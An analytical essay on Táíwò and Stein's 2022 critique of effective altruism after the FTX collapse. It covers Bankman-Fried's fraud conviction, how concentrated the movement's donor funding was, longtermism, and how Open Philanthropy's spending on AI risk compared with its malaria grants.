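# Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò and Joshua Stein on effective altruism after the collapse of FTX

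## The article, its authors and the collapse of FTX

*Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* is a short opinion article that the philosophers Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò and Joshua Stein published in the Guardian in November 2022, soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous backer of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most, and acts on what it finds. Táíwò and Stein argue that the movement has let rich people decide what it works on. Unless it changes course, they write, it will become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors", like many charitable drives before it.

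Táíwò teaches at Georgetown University in Washington. In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), he treats reparations for slavery and colonialism as the building of a just world, which he thinks must now include climate policy. In *Elite Capture* (2022), he describes how well-placed people come to control projects and resources meant for many. The article plainly draws on this idea, though it never uses the phrase "elite capture". When the article appeared, Stein was a postdoctoral fellow at the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics and had written for Slate and Aeon.

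Táíwò and Stein were among many who criticized effective altruism that month. Le Grand and Roberts (2022), writing for the London School of Economics, noticed that the press was angrier at effective altruism than at crypto. Much of the criticism predated the scandal. Carmichael (2023) writes in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* that the criminal charges intensified suspicions people already held.

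### Effective altruism, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

The movement grew out of two small Oxford nonprofits, and Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) describes how they began. Giving What We Can started in 2009 to help people find effective charities and commit a substantial part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, followed two years later to work out which careers do the most good. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, co-founded both.

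Effective altruists compare their options more than most donors do. Someone who wants to help blind people could fund guide dog training in a rich country or cheap surgery that prevents blindness in a poor one. An effective altruist wants to know how many people each option helps per dollar, and is willing to drop the first if the second helps far more.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former hedge fund employees started in 2007, does this sort of comparing for the public. It recommends a small number of programmes, mostly in global health, that it judges to do the most good for the money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants itself. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the couple's fortune still supplies most of its money. It funds global health too, but also research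 on dangers such as advanced AI, where nobody can run a trial and count the lives saved. Táíwò and Stein criticise Open Philanthropy by name but never mention GiveWell, which is a pity because GiveWell's recommendations best show the movement's methods in practice.

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Quartz placed it at the centre of effective altruism. *Ineffective Altruism* (Malik, 2023) quotes MacAskill's argument that by earning as much as possible and giving to the best causes, "we can each save hundreds of lives". The reasoning depends on what would happen otherwise. If you turn down a job at a charity, somebody nearly as good will probably take it, so the charity loses little. But whoever takes a bank job in your place probably won't give half the salary away, so a banker who donates may do more good than a charity worker.

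That argument is weaker if the well-paid job does harm, or if good charity workers are hard to find. 80,000 Hours itself became less supportive of the idea, and by 2015 it advised that only a small proportion of people should earn to give over the long term.

### From MIT to a 25-year sentence

Bankman-Fried was the great success story of earning to give. MacAskill suggested the idea to him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT. He took a job trading securities at Jane Street, a New York firm, and later worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2017 he started Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, partly with borrowed money. In 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and coins to trade them.

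The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reports in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (2024) that Bankman-Fried told customers FTX kept their deposits apart from the company's own assets and gave Alameda no special treatment. Meanwhile, he had colleagues change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts. Customers' money went to repay Alameda's lenders, and into investments, property and political donations to candidates of both parties. False accounts hid this from investors and lenders. Prosecutors say he stole more than $8 billion from customers and defrauded FTX's investors of $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders of $1.3 billion.

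The scheme could last only while most customers left their money on the exchange. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token issued by FTX. Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, then announced that it would sell its holdings of the token. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX couldn't pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. The team at the FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried funded projects meant to improve the long-run future, resigned at about the same time.

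A jury found Sam Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024, according to the *Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive*, and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

Bankman-Fried still says that he is innocent and that FTX was a solvent business that suffered a run. The repayments make this superficially plausible. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reported that by the summer of 2026 FTX's estate put its cumulative payments to customers with allowed claims at 105% of what it owed them. One reason, White points out in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, is that FTX had bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic, which later became very valuable. But the 105% is less generous than it sounds, because the bankruptcy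 court prices each customer's coins at their value on 11 November 2022, in the middle of the crash, so customers missed the later gains.

In any case, whether the money came back makes no legal difference. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction and the sentence on 12 June 2026, reasoning that someone commits fraud when he uses a material lie to get another person's money, whether or not he wants that person to end up poorer. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) explains that, on this view, Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers as soon as he moved their deposits to Alameda, however firmly he believed that he might return them. The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes the judges as calling the evidence against him "conservatively stated, robust".

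Bankman-Fried has few options left. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026. In September he asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* lists his two questions: whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a prosecution of this kind, and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine. The government's reply was due on 16 November, and as of late October the court had not set a date for deciding whether to take the case. He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon, but White notes that the form he chose would restore rights such as voting after he has served his sentence and would not release him early.

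Táíwò and Stein wrote their article a year before the verdict in Bankman-Fried's trial. They first refer to his "alleged fraud" but drop the "alleged" within a few paragraphs. That was a risk at the time, but a jury has since convicted him of fraud.

### How the argument runs

Táíwò and Stein first recount Bankman-Fried's career. They say his reputation as an effective altruist helped to attract investment and probably distracted people from how odd his business sounded.

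Táíwò and Stein then give the movement some credit. They say its attention to statistics and efficiency led to "meaningful improvements" on ordinary charity, and they cite unconditional cash transfers to poor people through the charity GiveDirectly and work on global health, including pandemic preparedness. So they aren't attacking the practice of measuring what charities achieve. But the pandemic example is in tension with their later argument. Effective altruists have funded preparedness in large part because they fear a rare, catastrophic outbreak, perhaps an engineered one, and that is close to the kind of reasoning Táíwò and Stein go on to attack.

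The main argument starts from the structure of philanthropy, in which rich people give and poor people receive. A funder who dislikes what a charity does can stop paying, and few rules prevent funders from dictating how a charity spends its money. Effective altruism should have constrained donors, since anyone who accepts its standards has to give up favourite causes that waste money. Táíwò and Stein think that it failed to do so and gave donors new tools for getting their way, and so "practically invites the most egregious forms of capture by the rich".

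They support this with the example of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Whatever its philosophical merits, they say, longtermism lets technology billionaires present pet projects as rigorous concern for humanity, and they compare Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk with its spending on malaria nets. Their other example is earning to give. They say it flatters people who got rich on risky bets, and that a movement that recruits such people will tend to adopt their interests and worldview.

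The milder of their two conclusions is that the scandal casts doubt on the word "effective". They argue that fraud at a crypto company is far more likely than a robot apocalypse, so people who missed the first have little basis for claiming that they can manage the second. This argument has some merit, but not much. Bankman-Fried also used false accounts to fool FTX's investors, who had good reason to check because their own money was at stake. Spotting a liar is also a different skill from judging research on pandemics or AI. But the failure to spot the fraud does weaken any claim by the movement's leaders to be unusually good judges of the people they rely on.

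Táíwò and Stein conclude, more harshly, that the scandal casts doubt on the word "altruism", because the movement's organisations worked so closely with Bankman-Fried and promoted him as a champion. They then mention structural reforms that former effective altruists have proposed, such as giving the people whom charities affect a say, and complain that the movement has largely ignored these proposals. They finish by saying that "we aren't suckers", unlike people who would trust crypto billionaires with social progress.

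### Checking the article's account of events

Táíwò and Stein get most of Bankman-Fried's biography right, but their biggest omission is Alameda. They go straight from the Centre for Effective Altruism to FTX and say that he used clients' funds "to cover his own trades", which is a fair summary but leaves out the company that made the trades. This weakens their own case, because Alameda drew much of its early staff and money from effective altruists, so the movement's ties to Bankman-Fried's business began well before he was a famous donor.

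They also write that prominent effective altruists, "including MacAskill", staffed the FTX Future Fund and the FTX Foundation. (The fund was part of the foundation, though Le Grand and Roberts also count them as two charities.) MacAskill was an adviser to the fund, not an employee. That distinction matters to the question of who was responsible for running the fund, but very little to an argument about influence, since an adviser helps to direct the money and MacAskill signed the team's joint letter of resignation.

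Their remark about a Ponzi scheme is less precise. It refers to an April 2022 podcast on which Bankman-Fried explained "yield farming", a practice in which people deposit crypto tokens to earn more tokens, and the columnist Matt Levine replied that it sounded like a Ponzi business. Táíwò and Stein call this "his crypto approach", but Bankman-Fried was describing something common across the crypto industry. The fraud at FTX also consisted of taking deposits that customers believed were safe, rather than paying early investors with the money of later ones, as a Ponzi scheme does. The podcast was still a warning about how casually he talked about other people's money, which is enough to support the article's point.

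Táíwò and Stein put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $16 billion, close to the $15.6 billion The Washington Post gave for 7 November 2022. It had peaked at $26.5 billion, according to The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*. All three figures depend on valuing his companies as if they were sound. Táíwò and Stein call him the movement's wealthiest member "by far", and on paper he may have been, but Moskovitz and Tuna had given away much more.

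The article briefly calls MacAskill "a liaison between two of the richest men on the planet", which is accurate but cryptic. In March 2022 he texted Elon Musk offering to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, who was interested in Musk's plans for Twitter.

Zhao is their weakest example. Táíwò and Stein cite his plan to keep building his $33 billion fortune and give away 99% of it before he dies as a sign that earning to give appeals to crypto investors. They offer no evidence that he took the idea from effective altruism. The plan also does not fit the idea very well, because people who earn to give normally donate out of each year's income, while Zhao proposes to keep the money for now. At most, the example shows that very rich people can find reasons to delay giving without being influenced by the movement.

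None of these slips weakens the main argument, and neither does the best-known defence of the movement at the time. The New Republic reported that MacAskill condemned Bankman-Fried on Twitter and posted passages from one of his own books to show that effective altruism rules out such conduct. He was answering critics in general, not Táíwò and Stein, who don't claim that effective altruism calls for stealing. They object to the power that donors have over a charity's money, and their objection would apply equally to a billionaire who had earned his fortune honestly.

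## How dependence on rich donors can shape a movement

Táíwò and Stein make their case about capture in a few paragraphs and never set out its steps. The argument seems to go like this:

1. Charities need money from donors.
2. Donors can stop giving if they dislike what a charity does.
3. Few rules prevent donors from deciding how charities use the money.
4. So a movement that courts very rich donors will come to follow their interests, unless something restrains them.
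5. Effective altruism courted very rich donors and built nothing that restrained them.
6. So effective altruism has come to follow the interests of its very rich donors.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, though they apply to almost any museum or university too. The fourth is much weaker. The power to withdraw money matters only when the donor and the charity want different things, and in Bankman-Fried's case the movement influenced the donor first, since MacAskill won him over years before he had a fortune. Earning to give is supposed to work this way, by making rich donors out of people who already hold the movement's ideas.

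That offers some protection, but people may change once they are rich. A movement also contains many ideas, so a donor who sincerely believes in it can still favour some over others.

### Orders, anticipation and selection

The fourth premise also conflates three claims. One is that donors give orders, for example by telling a charity what to work on or overruling the staff who are supposed to decide. This should leave evidence, such as conditions attached to grants or recommendations that the funder rejected.

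Rich donors can also shape a movement because recipients anticipate what they want. A director who knows a funder's tastes may quietly drop a project that would annoy them, without being told to. To show this, you'd want examples of charities that changed their plans or kept quiet before the funder had said anything, and ideally a comparison with similar charities that don't rely on that funder.

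When Táíwò and Stein complain about "research that excites their donors", they may mean that donors can shape a movement without any individual changing course. Suppose a movement has ten ideas and billionaires like two of them. Those two get the salaries, offices and student programmes, and after some years most people in the movement work on them and believe in them. The claim that the movement selects ideas donors like is the hardest to prove, because good ideas attract money too. You would have to show that the favoured ideas grew faster than their merits can explain, and people disagree about the merits.

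Táíwò's concept of elite capture fits selection best. In his book, elite capture tends to happen when some people have more resources and better access than everyone else, even if no one plans it. But the elites he describes are often a group's own better-placed members, whereas in the article he and Stein mostly blame outsiders with money. Effective altruism has both rich outsiders and well-placed members, such as the philosophers and fund managers who advised Bankman-Fried.

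The idea of elite capture also doesn't fully fit rich donors, because it concerns resources meant for many, and a billionaire's fortune is, at least legally, the billionaire's own. Rich donors could, however, capture the movement's reputation and the careers of the people who joined it.

### How few people supplied the money

*Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) gives Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that, as of July 2021, donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, accounted for $22.5 billion and the FTX team for $16.5 billion, so two groups of donors held about 85% of the money. Todd valued the pledges of ordinary Giving What We Can members at $0.5 billion, assuming that 80% of them would drop out.

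Todd warned that the total "could easily be off by $10 billion" and that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a crash. The FTX founders' shares later became worthless. Without them, Good Ventures makes up about three quarters of the total, at 2021 prices. Actual giving was a little less concentrated. Todd thought the movement gave away about $420 million a year, 60% of it through Open Philanthropy.

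The movement's leaders regarded this wealth as an achievement. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) calculated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion in potential funding for about $200 million of spending, a return of 150 to 1, and he expected more outreach to bring in more money. This is good evidence that effective altruism courted the rich. He also recognised the danger in premise 2, writing that before FTX the movement's funding could have fallen considerably if Moskovitz and Tuna had become interested in something else.

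He also came close to conceding selection. He worried that people would have an incentive to "believe whatever will help them get funding", though he guessed that too much deference to clever people was the bigger danger. He argued that with so much money available, it had become less important to find the most cost-effective projects and more important to find ones that could absorb large sums. This is sensible if you have billions to spend and few good places to spend them, but it means that the arrival of two fortunes changed what the movement looked for in a project without any donor having to ask.

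As an example of restraint within the movement, MacAskill pointed to regranting, in which the FTX Future Fund gave other people budgets to award grants themselves. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by the middle of that year it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its own staff had chosen $73 million of that total, and more than 100 regrantors had chosen $31 million. The regrantors' budgets went up to a few million dollars, but most were closer to $100,000 than to that maximum.

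Regranting seems to have spread the work of finding projects more than the power to decide which ones to fund. Regrantors found projects that the staff had never heard of, but the fund chose the regrantors and screened their grants. It said it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of those grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantors.

The fund's largest category was effective altruism itself, at $34 million, ahead of $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophe and $20 million for AI. By September its awards had reached $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). They included $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, a philanthropic adviser that listed MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, among its advisers.

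The Longview grant was probably less troubling than it looks. The money was meant for Longview's own grantmaking, so much of it would presumably have gone to others. The fund also offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism, which suggests it wanted more than agreement. Still, people who advised or ran the fund had close ties to organisations that depended on it, so an outsider would have had little reason to trust the arrangement.

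Some organizations were able to refuse money. The fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but Kahn reports that its trustees turned it down after due diligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism had told the British charity regulator that losing major donors was a significant risk, which it planned to manage with better systems and financial forecasting. Those measures might help it survive a donor's departure, but they wouldn't make disagreeing with donors any easier.

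### The messages to Musk, and the case of Zhao

Táíwò and Stein cite MacAskill's dealings with Elon Musk as an example of courting the rich. Bove (2022) describes their messages in *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer*. MacAskill told Musk that Bankman-Fried had been interested in buying Twitter and making it "better for the world". Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill replied that he could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion, possibly $8 billion, and perhaps $15 billion with outside financing. Musk then asked MacAskill to vouch for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill did, and added that both men cared about humanity's long-term future.

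Bankman-Fried backed off the idea after a phone call with Musk, according to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022). But some effective altruists were unhappy when they learned of it. In the online discussion *Will MacAskill's role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk*, one commenter objected that MacAskill had done more than put two people in touch, because he had named sums and vouched for Bankman-Fried. Another replied that MacAskill was presumably repeating what Bankman-Fried had told him about the money.

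Táíwò and Stein say that by such choices MacAskill was "guaranteeing" that the movement's agenda would follow the interests of the rich. That is too strong, because buying Twitter was never on the movement's agenda and one introduction could not guarantee what that agenda would be. MacAskill may also have thought the purchase would do good. But he did lend his credibility, and some of the movement's, to a donor's business venture, which is roughly what you would expect from someone keen to keep a donor happy.

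Zhao seems to have had no tie to effective altruism. In the 2021 interview announcing his plan to give his fortune away, he compared himself to wealthy founders since John D. Rockefeller and didn't mention effective altruism, at least as CoinDesk's *Binance CEO CZ Says He Plans to Give Away Vast Majority* (2021) reports it. His one recorded comment on the movement came days after FTX failed, when he tweeted that he thought effective altruism was "a bad word now", according to Coin Edition's *‘Effective Altruism’ Is Now A Bad Word, Says Binance CEO CZ* (2022).

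### Two defences of taking billionaires' money

Effective altruists said little about the article. A summary on the movement's main online forum drew seven comments, a few of which discussed the risk of capture by donors. One commenter agreed that the risk was real, because even if a billionaire never makes a demand, the people he funds know that he could take the money away. That commenter thought the movement should seek many small donations and be harder on the powerful.

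Another reader thought that Moskovitz's money had hardly been diverted from the best uses, and that only the political part of Bankman-Fried's spending had been poor. This reader advised asking billionaires to give their money to Open Philanthropy and stay out of the decisions. A third objected that this would only shift control from one man to a small board, which would be an improvement but not nearly enough.

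The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has given the fullest defence of billionaire philanthropy, though he is answering the movement's critics in general and not Táíwò and Stein. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), he argues that as long as billionaires exist, we should prefer that they spend their money in ways that help people, and that we can campaign for a more equal society in the meantime. If billionaires' giving always did more harm than good, the best thing for them to do might be to pay extra tax voluntarily. Chappell doubts that many people believe this, but even if it were true, it would be a conclusion about how to do the most good and not an objection to effective altruism.

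Chappell defends earning to give in a similar way. Helping people indirectly is still helping them, so if you would give away the extra income, you have a good moral reason to choose the better-paid of two permissible jobs. But he accepts that a career as a hitman may be wrong no matter how much the hitman donates, and the same presumably applies to a career in fraud.

These arguments are mostly right, but Táíwò and Stein could accept nearly all of them and still doubt, as they do, that a movement can depend on billionaires' money and keep its own judgement. In a footnote Chappell mentions the worry that relying on a few billionaires "might distort EA organizations, culture, etc." and sets it aside as beyond the scope of his paper. That's reasonable in a paper about principles, since a principle can be sound even if the people who hold it behave badly, but it leaves the article's main charge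 unanswered.

Chappell also appeals to incentives when he discusses the critics, suggesting that wealthy academics have social and financial reasons to prefer moral views on which saying the right things counts for more than giving money away. He may be right, but if incentives can influence professors' moral views, they can surely influence the views of people whose salaries come from two or three fortunes.

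### What Moskovitz's foundation stopped funding

The forum reader's advice to let billionaires pay and Open Philanthropy decide was tested in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and that by default it would not take on new ones for a while. The foundation said it had made this decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff. It also said that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

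The forum post *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* notes that neither organisation published a list of the causes. One commenter's unofficial list included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Alexander Berger wrote on Open Philanthropy's behalf that its staff had been interested in exploring whether digital minds could matter morally, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund the work.

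Good Ventures' official reason was that so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin. Moskovitz gave a more personal reason in the discussion under Berger's post. Every cause took some of his energy, he wrote, and he found it harder to give that energy where he lacked conviction. His example was money for insects that could have gone to chickens, cows or pigs. He thought someone might yet persuade him about insects, but he had thought about it for a long time and nobody had. He had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

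This is the best evidence for the claim that donors give orders, although the donor's power here was closer to a veto. Open Philanthropy's staff thought a field was promising, but the donor refused to fund it. Donors have no duty to fund everything, but when one foundation supplies most of a field's money, its refusal can nearly close the field down. That's why the concentration of funding matters so much to the argument. The episode also shows the weakness of the forum reader's advice, since Open Philanthropy was never independent enough for the role the reader proposed. Coefficient Giving's *The story behind our new name* says that for most of its history the organization worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

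But the episode fits badly with the article's other claim, that billionaires pull a sensible movement towards exotic pet projects, because here the professionals wanted to explore the exotic causes and the billionaire pulled back. Berger's post prompted fears that animals would lose out to AI, and a reply explained that the budget for farm animals would stay the same and that some of the abandoned work was related to AI.

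The same discussion has some evidence of anticipation. One grantee said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged attempts to bring in other funders, often through casual conversations with its staff and people close to them. Moskovitz apologised for the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". After hearing how others felt, he also accepted that his decisions had a "chilling effect", which he said he hadn't intended. Although he didn't dismiss these recollections, they come from people with grievances, and nobody has settled the matter by comparing their charities with less dependent ones.

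By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly relented and was willing to consider work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. That was good news for researchers in those fields, but their prospects had again depended on what one couple was willing to support.

### More donors, and the money from Anthropic

Berger called the reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes, and his organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has looked hard for other funders. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and had already more than doubled that in 2025. It is turning its programmes into funds that several donors can join. One of the first, which works to reduce lead poisoning, raised over $125 million from a dozen partners.

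Todd's estimate for the whole movement seems to have no recent equivalent, so it's hard to say how far the concentration has fallen. With more donors, a cause should survive more easily when one of them loses interest. But Táíwò and Stein object to control by the rich as a group, and a dozen partners who can raise $125 million between them are still a very small and wealthy group.

Much larger sums may come from AI companies. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that these pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price. About half the company's staff also take part in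 its donation programme. By one estimate they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion.

None of this money is committed to effective altruism yet, and perhaps little of it ever will be. The founders haven't chosen recipients, and according to the company's filing, their pledges are voluntary and revocable. But even a small part of these sums would matter. A fifth of the founders' pledge would equal everything that Todd credited to Good Ventures in 2021.

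If effective altruist charities receive much of this money, they'll again depend on a handful of donors and the share price of one company, as they did with FTX. The donors would also keep their power over that company. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that, under Anthropic's rules, a founder can give away 98% of the shares held at the listing and still help to cast the founders' controlling vote. However, a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A charity that studied the dangers of AI and depended on gifts of Anthropic shares would have an obvious reason to go easy on the company, whether or not anyone asked it to. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs.

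## Longtermism and the comparison of AI risk with malaria

Longtermism is Táíwò and Stein's main example of an idea that suits rich donors. MacAskill defends a modest form of it in *What We Owe the Future*, where the long-run future is one key moral priority among others. Strong longtermism is the view that in the most important choices we face today, the effects on the far future matter more than anything else.

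Both forms of longtermism start from the premises that people who live a thousand years from now will matter as much as people alive today, that they could vastly outnumber us if humanity survives, and that some things we do now may affect whether they exist and how well they live. Strong longtermism adds the claim that their numbers outweigh nearly everything else. Critics usually attack this version. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022), for instance, describes a calculation in which trillions of unborn people create a greater obligation than the billions now living.

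Chappell compares time with space to defend the claim that future people matter. Most of his readers already accept that they shouldn't ignore a child dying of malaria just because the child is far away, and he sees no reason to treat distance in time differently.

It is harder to show that we should want more people to exist, because people who never exist can't miss anything. Some philosophers hold that an extra miserable life makes the world worse but an extra happy life doesn't make it better. Chappell replies that on this view the best outcome would be for humanity to die out voluntarily, since that would prevent all future misery and lose nothing of value. He suggests a middle position that gives extra weight to people who already exist but some weight to good lives that could come later. Even a small weight adds up if enough lives are at stake.

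This is a good case for the modest form of longtermism. But Chappell leaves open what longtermists should do in practice, and the disagreement about that is mostly over whether anyone can predictably improve the far future.

Táíwò and Stein misleadingly describe longtermism as giving priority to unlikely catastrophes "in the far future". The catastrophes longtermists fear most, such as an engineered pandemic or AI that escapes human control, could happen within decades and kill people alive now.

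### Longtermism as a "rhetorical device"

Táíwò and Stein don't try to refute longtermism. They call it "a powerful rhetorical device", which is a claim about how billionaires use the idea and could be true even if longtermism is correct. Similarly, oil companies can use concern about the climate to promote themselves even though the climate is warming.

Chappell suspects that some of the backlash against longtermism comes from dislike of supporters such as Elon Musk. He objects that guilt by association is a bad way to judge ideas, since Hitler's vegetarianism gives us no reason to torture animals. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects longtermism because Musk likes it, but Táíwò and Stein don't make that argument.

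Their claim needs evidence about donors, and they offer very little. They would have to show that billionaires already wanted to fund AI research and took up the philosophy afterwards to justify it. MIT Technology Review provides some circumstantial evidence, listing several people with technology or cryptocurrency fortunes among the donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on AI risk. But one of those donors, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also gave GiveWell $53 million in 2021, according to Arjmand (2022), in *Update on GiveWell's strategy*, and let GiveWell decide how to use it. Someone who only wanted to justify funding his own interests would be unlikely to do that.

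Chappell also answers critics other than Táíwò and Stein who say that effective altruism does harm in practice, for example by giving "moral cover" to the wealthy. He argues that denouncing the movement also gives moral cover, to comfortable people who would rather not donate. If a critic talks one person out of giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, which save a life for roughly $5,000, about ten more people will die each year. Chappell concludes that the movement's political opponents have "very likely caused the deaths of a great many children".

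His arithmetic is fine, but he cites no evidence that such denunciations reduce giving. The charge would also be odd against Táíwò and Stein, who praise cash transfers and complain that malaria nets get too little money. Readers who took their article seriously might well buy nets, though any who remembered only the headline might give nothing.

### Checking the $80 million and the $30 million

To support their charge, Táíwò and Stein say that in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to the study of risks from advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets.

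The AI figure is about right. Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?* puts it at roughly $82 million, level with farm animal welfare. Táíwò and Stein say AI received the second-most money of any issue, but they don't mention that global health came first.

The malaria figure seems to be wrong. GiveWell recorded no money from Open Philanthropy to the Against Malaria Foundation between February 2021 and January 2022. GiveWell (2021) reports that the $30 million left from Open Philanthropy's 2020 commitment went to other charities in early 2021. Open Philanthropy doesn't list a $30 million grant to the foundation in any year. Táíwò and Stein may have confused the foundation with another charity, Malaria Consortium, which received about that much from Open Philanthropy for nets.

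| Open Philanthropy's funding in 2021 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | about $82 million |
| Malaria Consortium, preventive medicine | $48.0 million |
| Malaria Consortium, nets | $30.3 million |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $0 |
| All charities GiveWell recommended, including the three rows above | $251.7 million |

Táíwò and Stein compare a whole field with one charity. This is a bigger problem than the $30 million figure, and changing that figure to zero would seem to help their argument. GiveWell directed $88.8 million from other donors to the Against Malaria Foundation that year, so the foundation was hardly neglected. Open Philanthropy's two contributions to Malaria Consortium total $78 million, almost as much as it spent on AI.

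Open Philanthropy had promised far more than that to global health. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell directed about $252 million within the year, set aside $30 million for charities that met certain conditions, and kept $19 million for 2022. Arjmand puts spending higher, at about $280 million, apparently including the conditional money. Even $252 million is about three times what AI received. Inside Philanthropy gives a smaller total for global health, $137 million, perhaps because it counted grants differently, but this is still well above the total for AI.

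The wider movement had similar priorities. *Historical EA funding data* (2022) tallied $2.6 billion in grants since 2012 and found that about 63% went to global health. That share is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that effective altruists fund exciting research "rather than" proven solutions.

The AI spending was also less exotic than the article suggests. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $38.9 million over three years for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies security and AI policy. The center is a think tank at Georgetown, where Táíwò and Stein both worked. The grant equals nearly half of the year's AI total.

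Another $80 million also probably wouldn't have bought many more nets in 2021. In November of that year, GiveWell expected to hold back about $110 million because it thought it would find much better uses for the money over the next few years. It then found more good uses than it had expected and held back less. Still, GiveWell could have saved the extra money for later, so Open Philanthropy did face a choice between AI and malaria.

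### How much AI work would have to achieve

GiveWell estimates that its $187 million of malaria spending in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives, or one for about every $5,200. At about $5,000 a life, $80 million would save 16,000 people.

We can compare AI work with the malaria spending by using expected value, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Work that cuts the chance of this by an amount *p* saves 8 billion × *p* lives in expectation. To match the 16,000 lives saved by the malaria spending, *p* has to be 16,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or two in a million.

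The threshold depends slightly on the assumptions. Arjmand assumed that Open Philanthropy's future money would save a life for every $10,000, and at that price AI work needs to reduce the risk by only one in a million. But GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, so counting years of life instead of lives would raise the threshold somewhat.

Whether $80 million can lower the chance that AI kills everyone by two in a million depends partly on how high that chance is. If it is 1%, the money would have to remove 1/5,000 of the risk. If it is 1 in 10,000, the money would have to remove 1/50 of the risk, which is a lot for a single year's grants to achieve.

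This arithmetic includes only people who are already alive. Chappell cites the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that reducing the risk of global catastrophe is probably cost-effective even if we consider only the interests of people alive today. So Táíwò and Stein are wrong to present the choice as one between public health and "billions of digital people", because even someone who thinks longtermism is nonsense can have reason to fund work on AI risk.

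However, you need some reason to believe that the money reduces the risk, and here Táíwò and Stein have a much better point. Suppose a grant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. The expected reduction is five in a million, well above the threshold. But if the grant is equally likely to increase the risk by the same amount, perhaps because the research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, its expected benefit is zero. Nobody can run a trial to find out which of these descriptions is right.

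Malaria estimates involve guesswork too. When GiveWell assessed nets for Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in early 2021, it had to guess when people would have received nets without the grant. It concluded that the money would mostly replace worn nets sooner, which lowered its estimate of the benefit. But GiveWell could survey households to see whether nets had arrived and how long they lasted. An error in its estimates might double the cost of saving a life, whereas two sensible people can disagree by a factor of a thousand about the value of an AI grant, or about whether it does any good.

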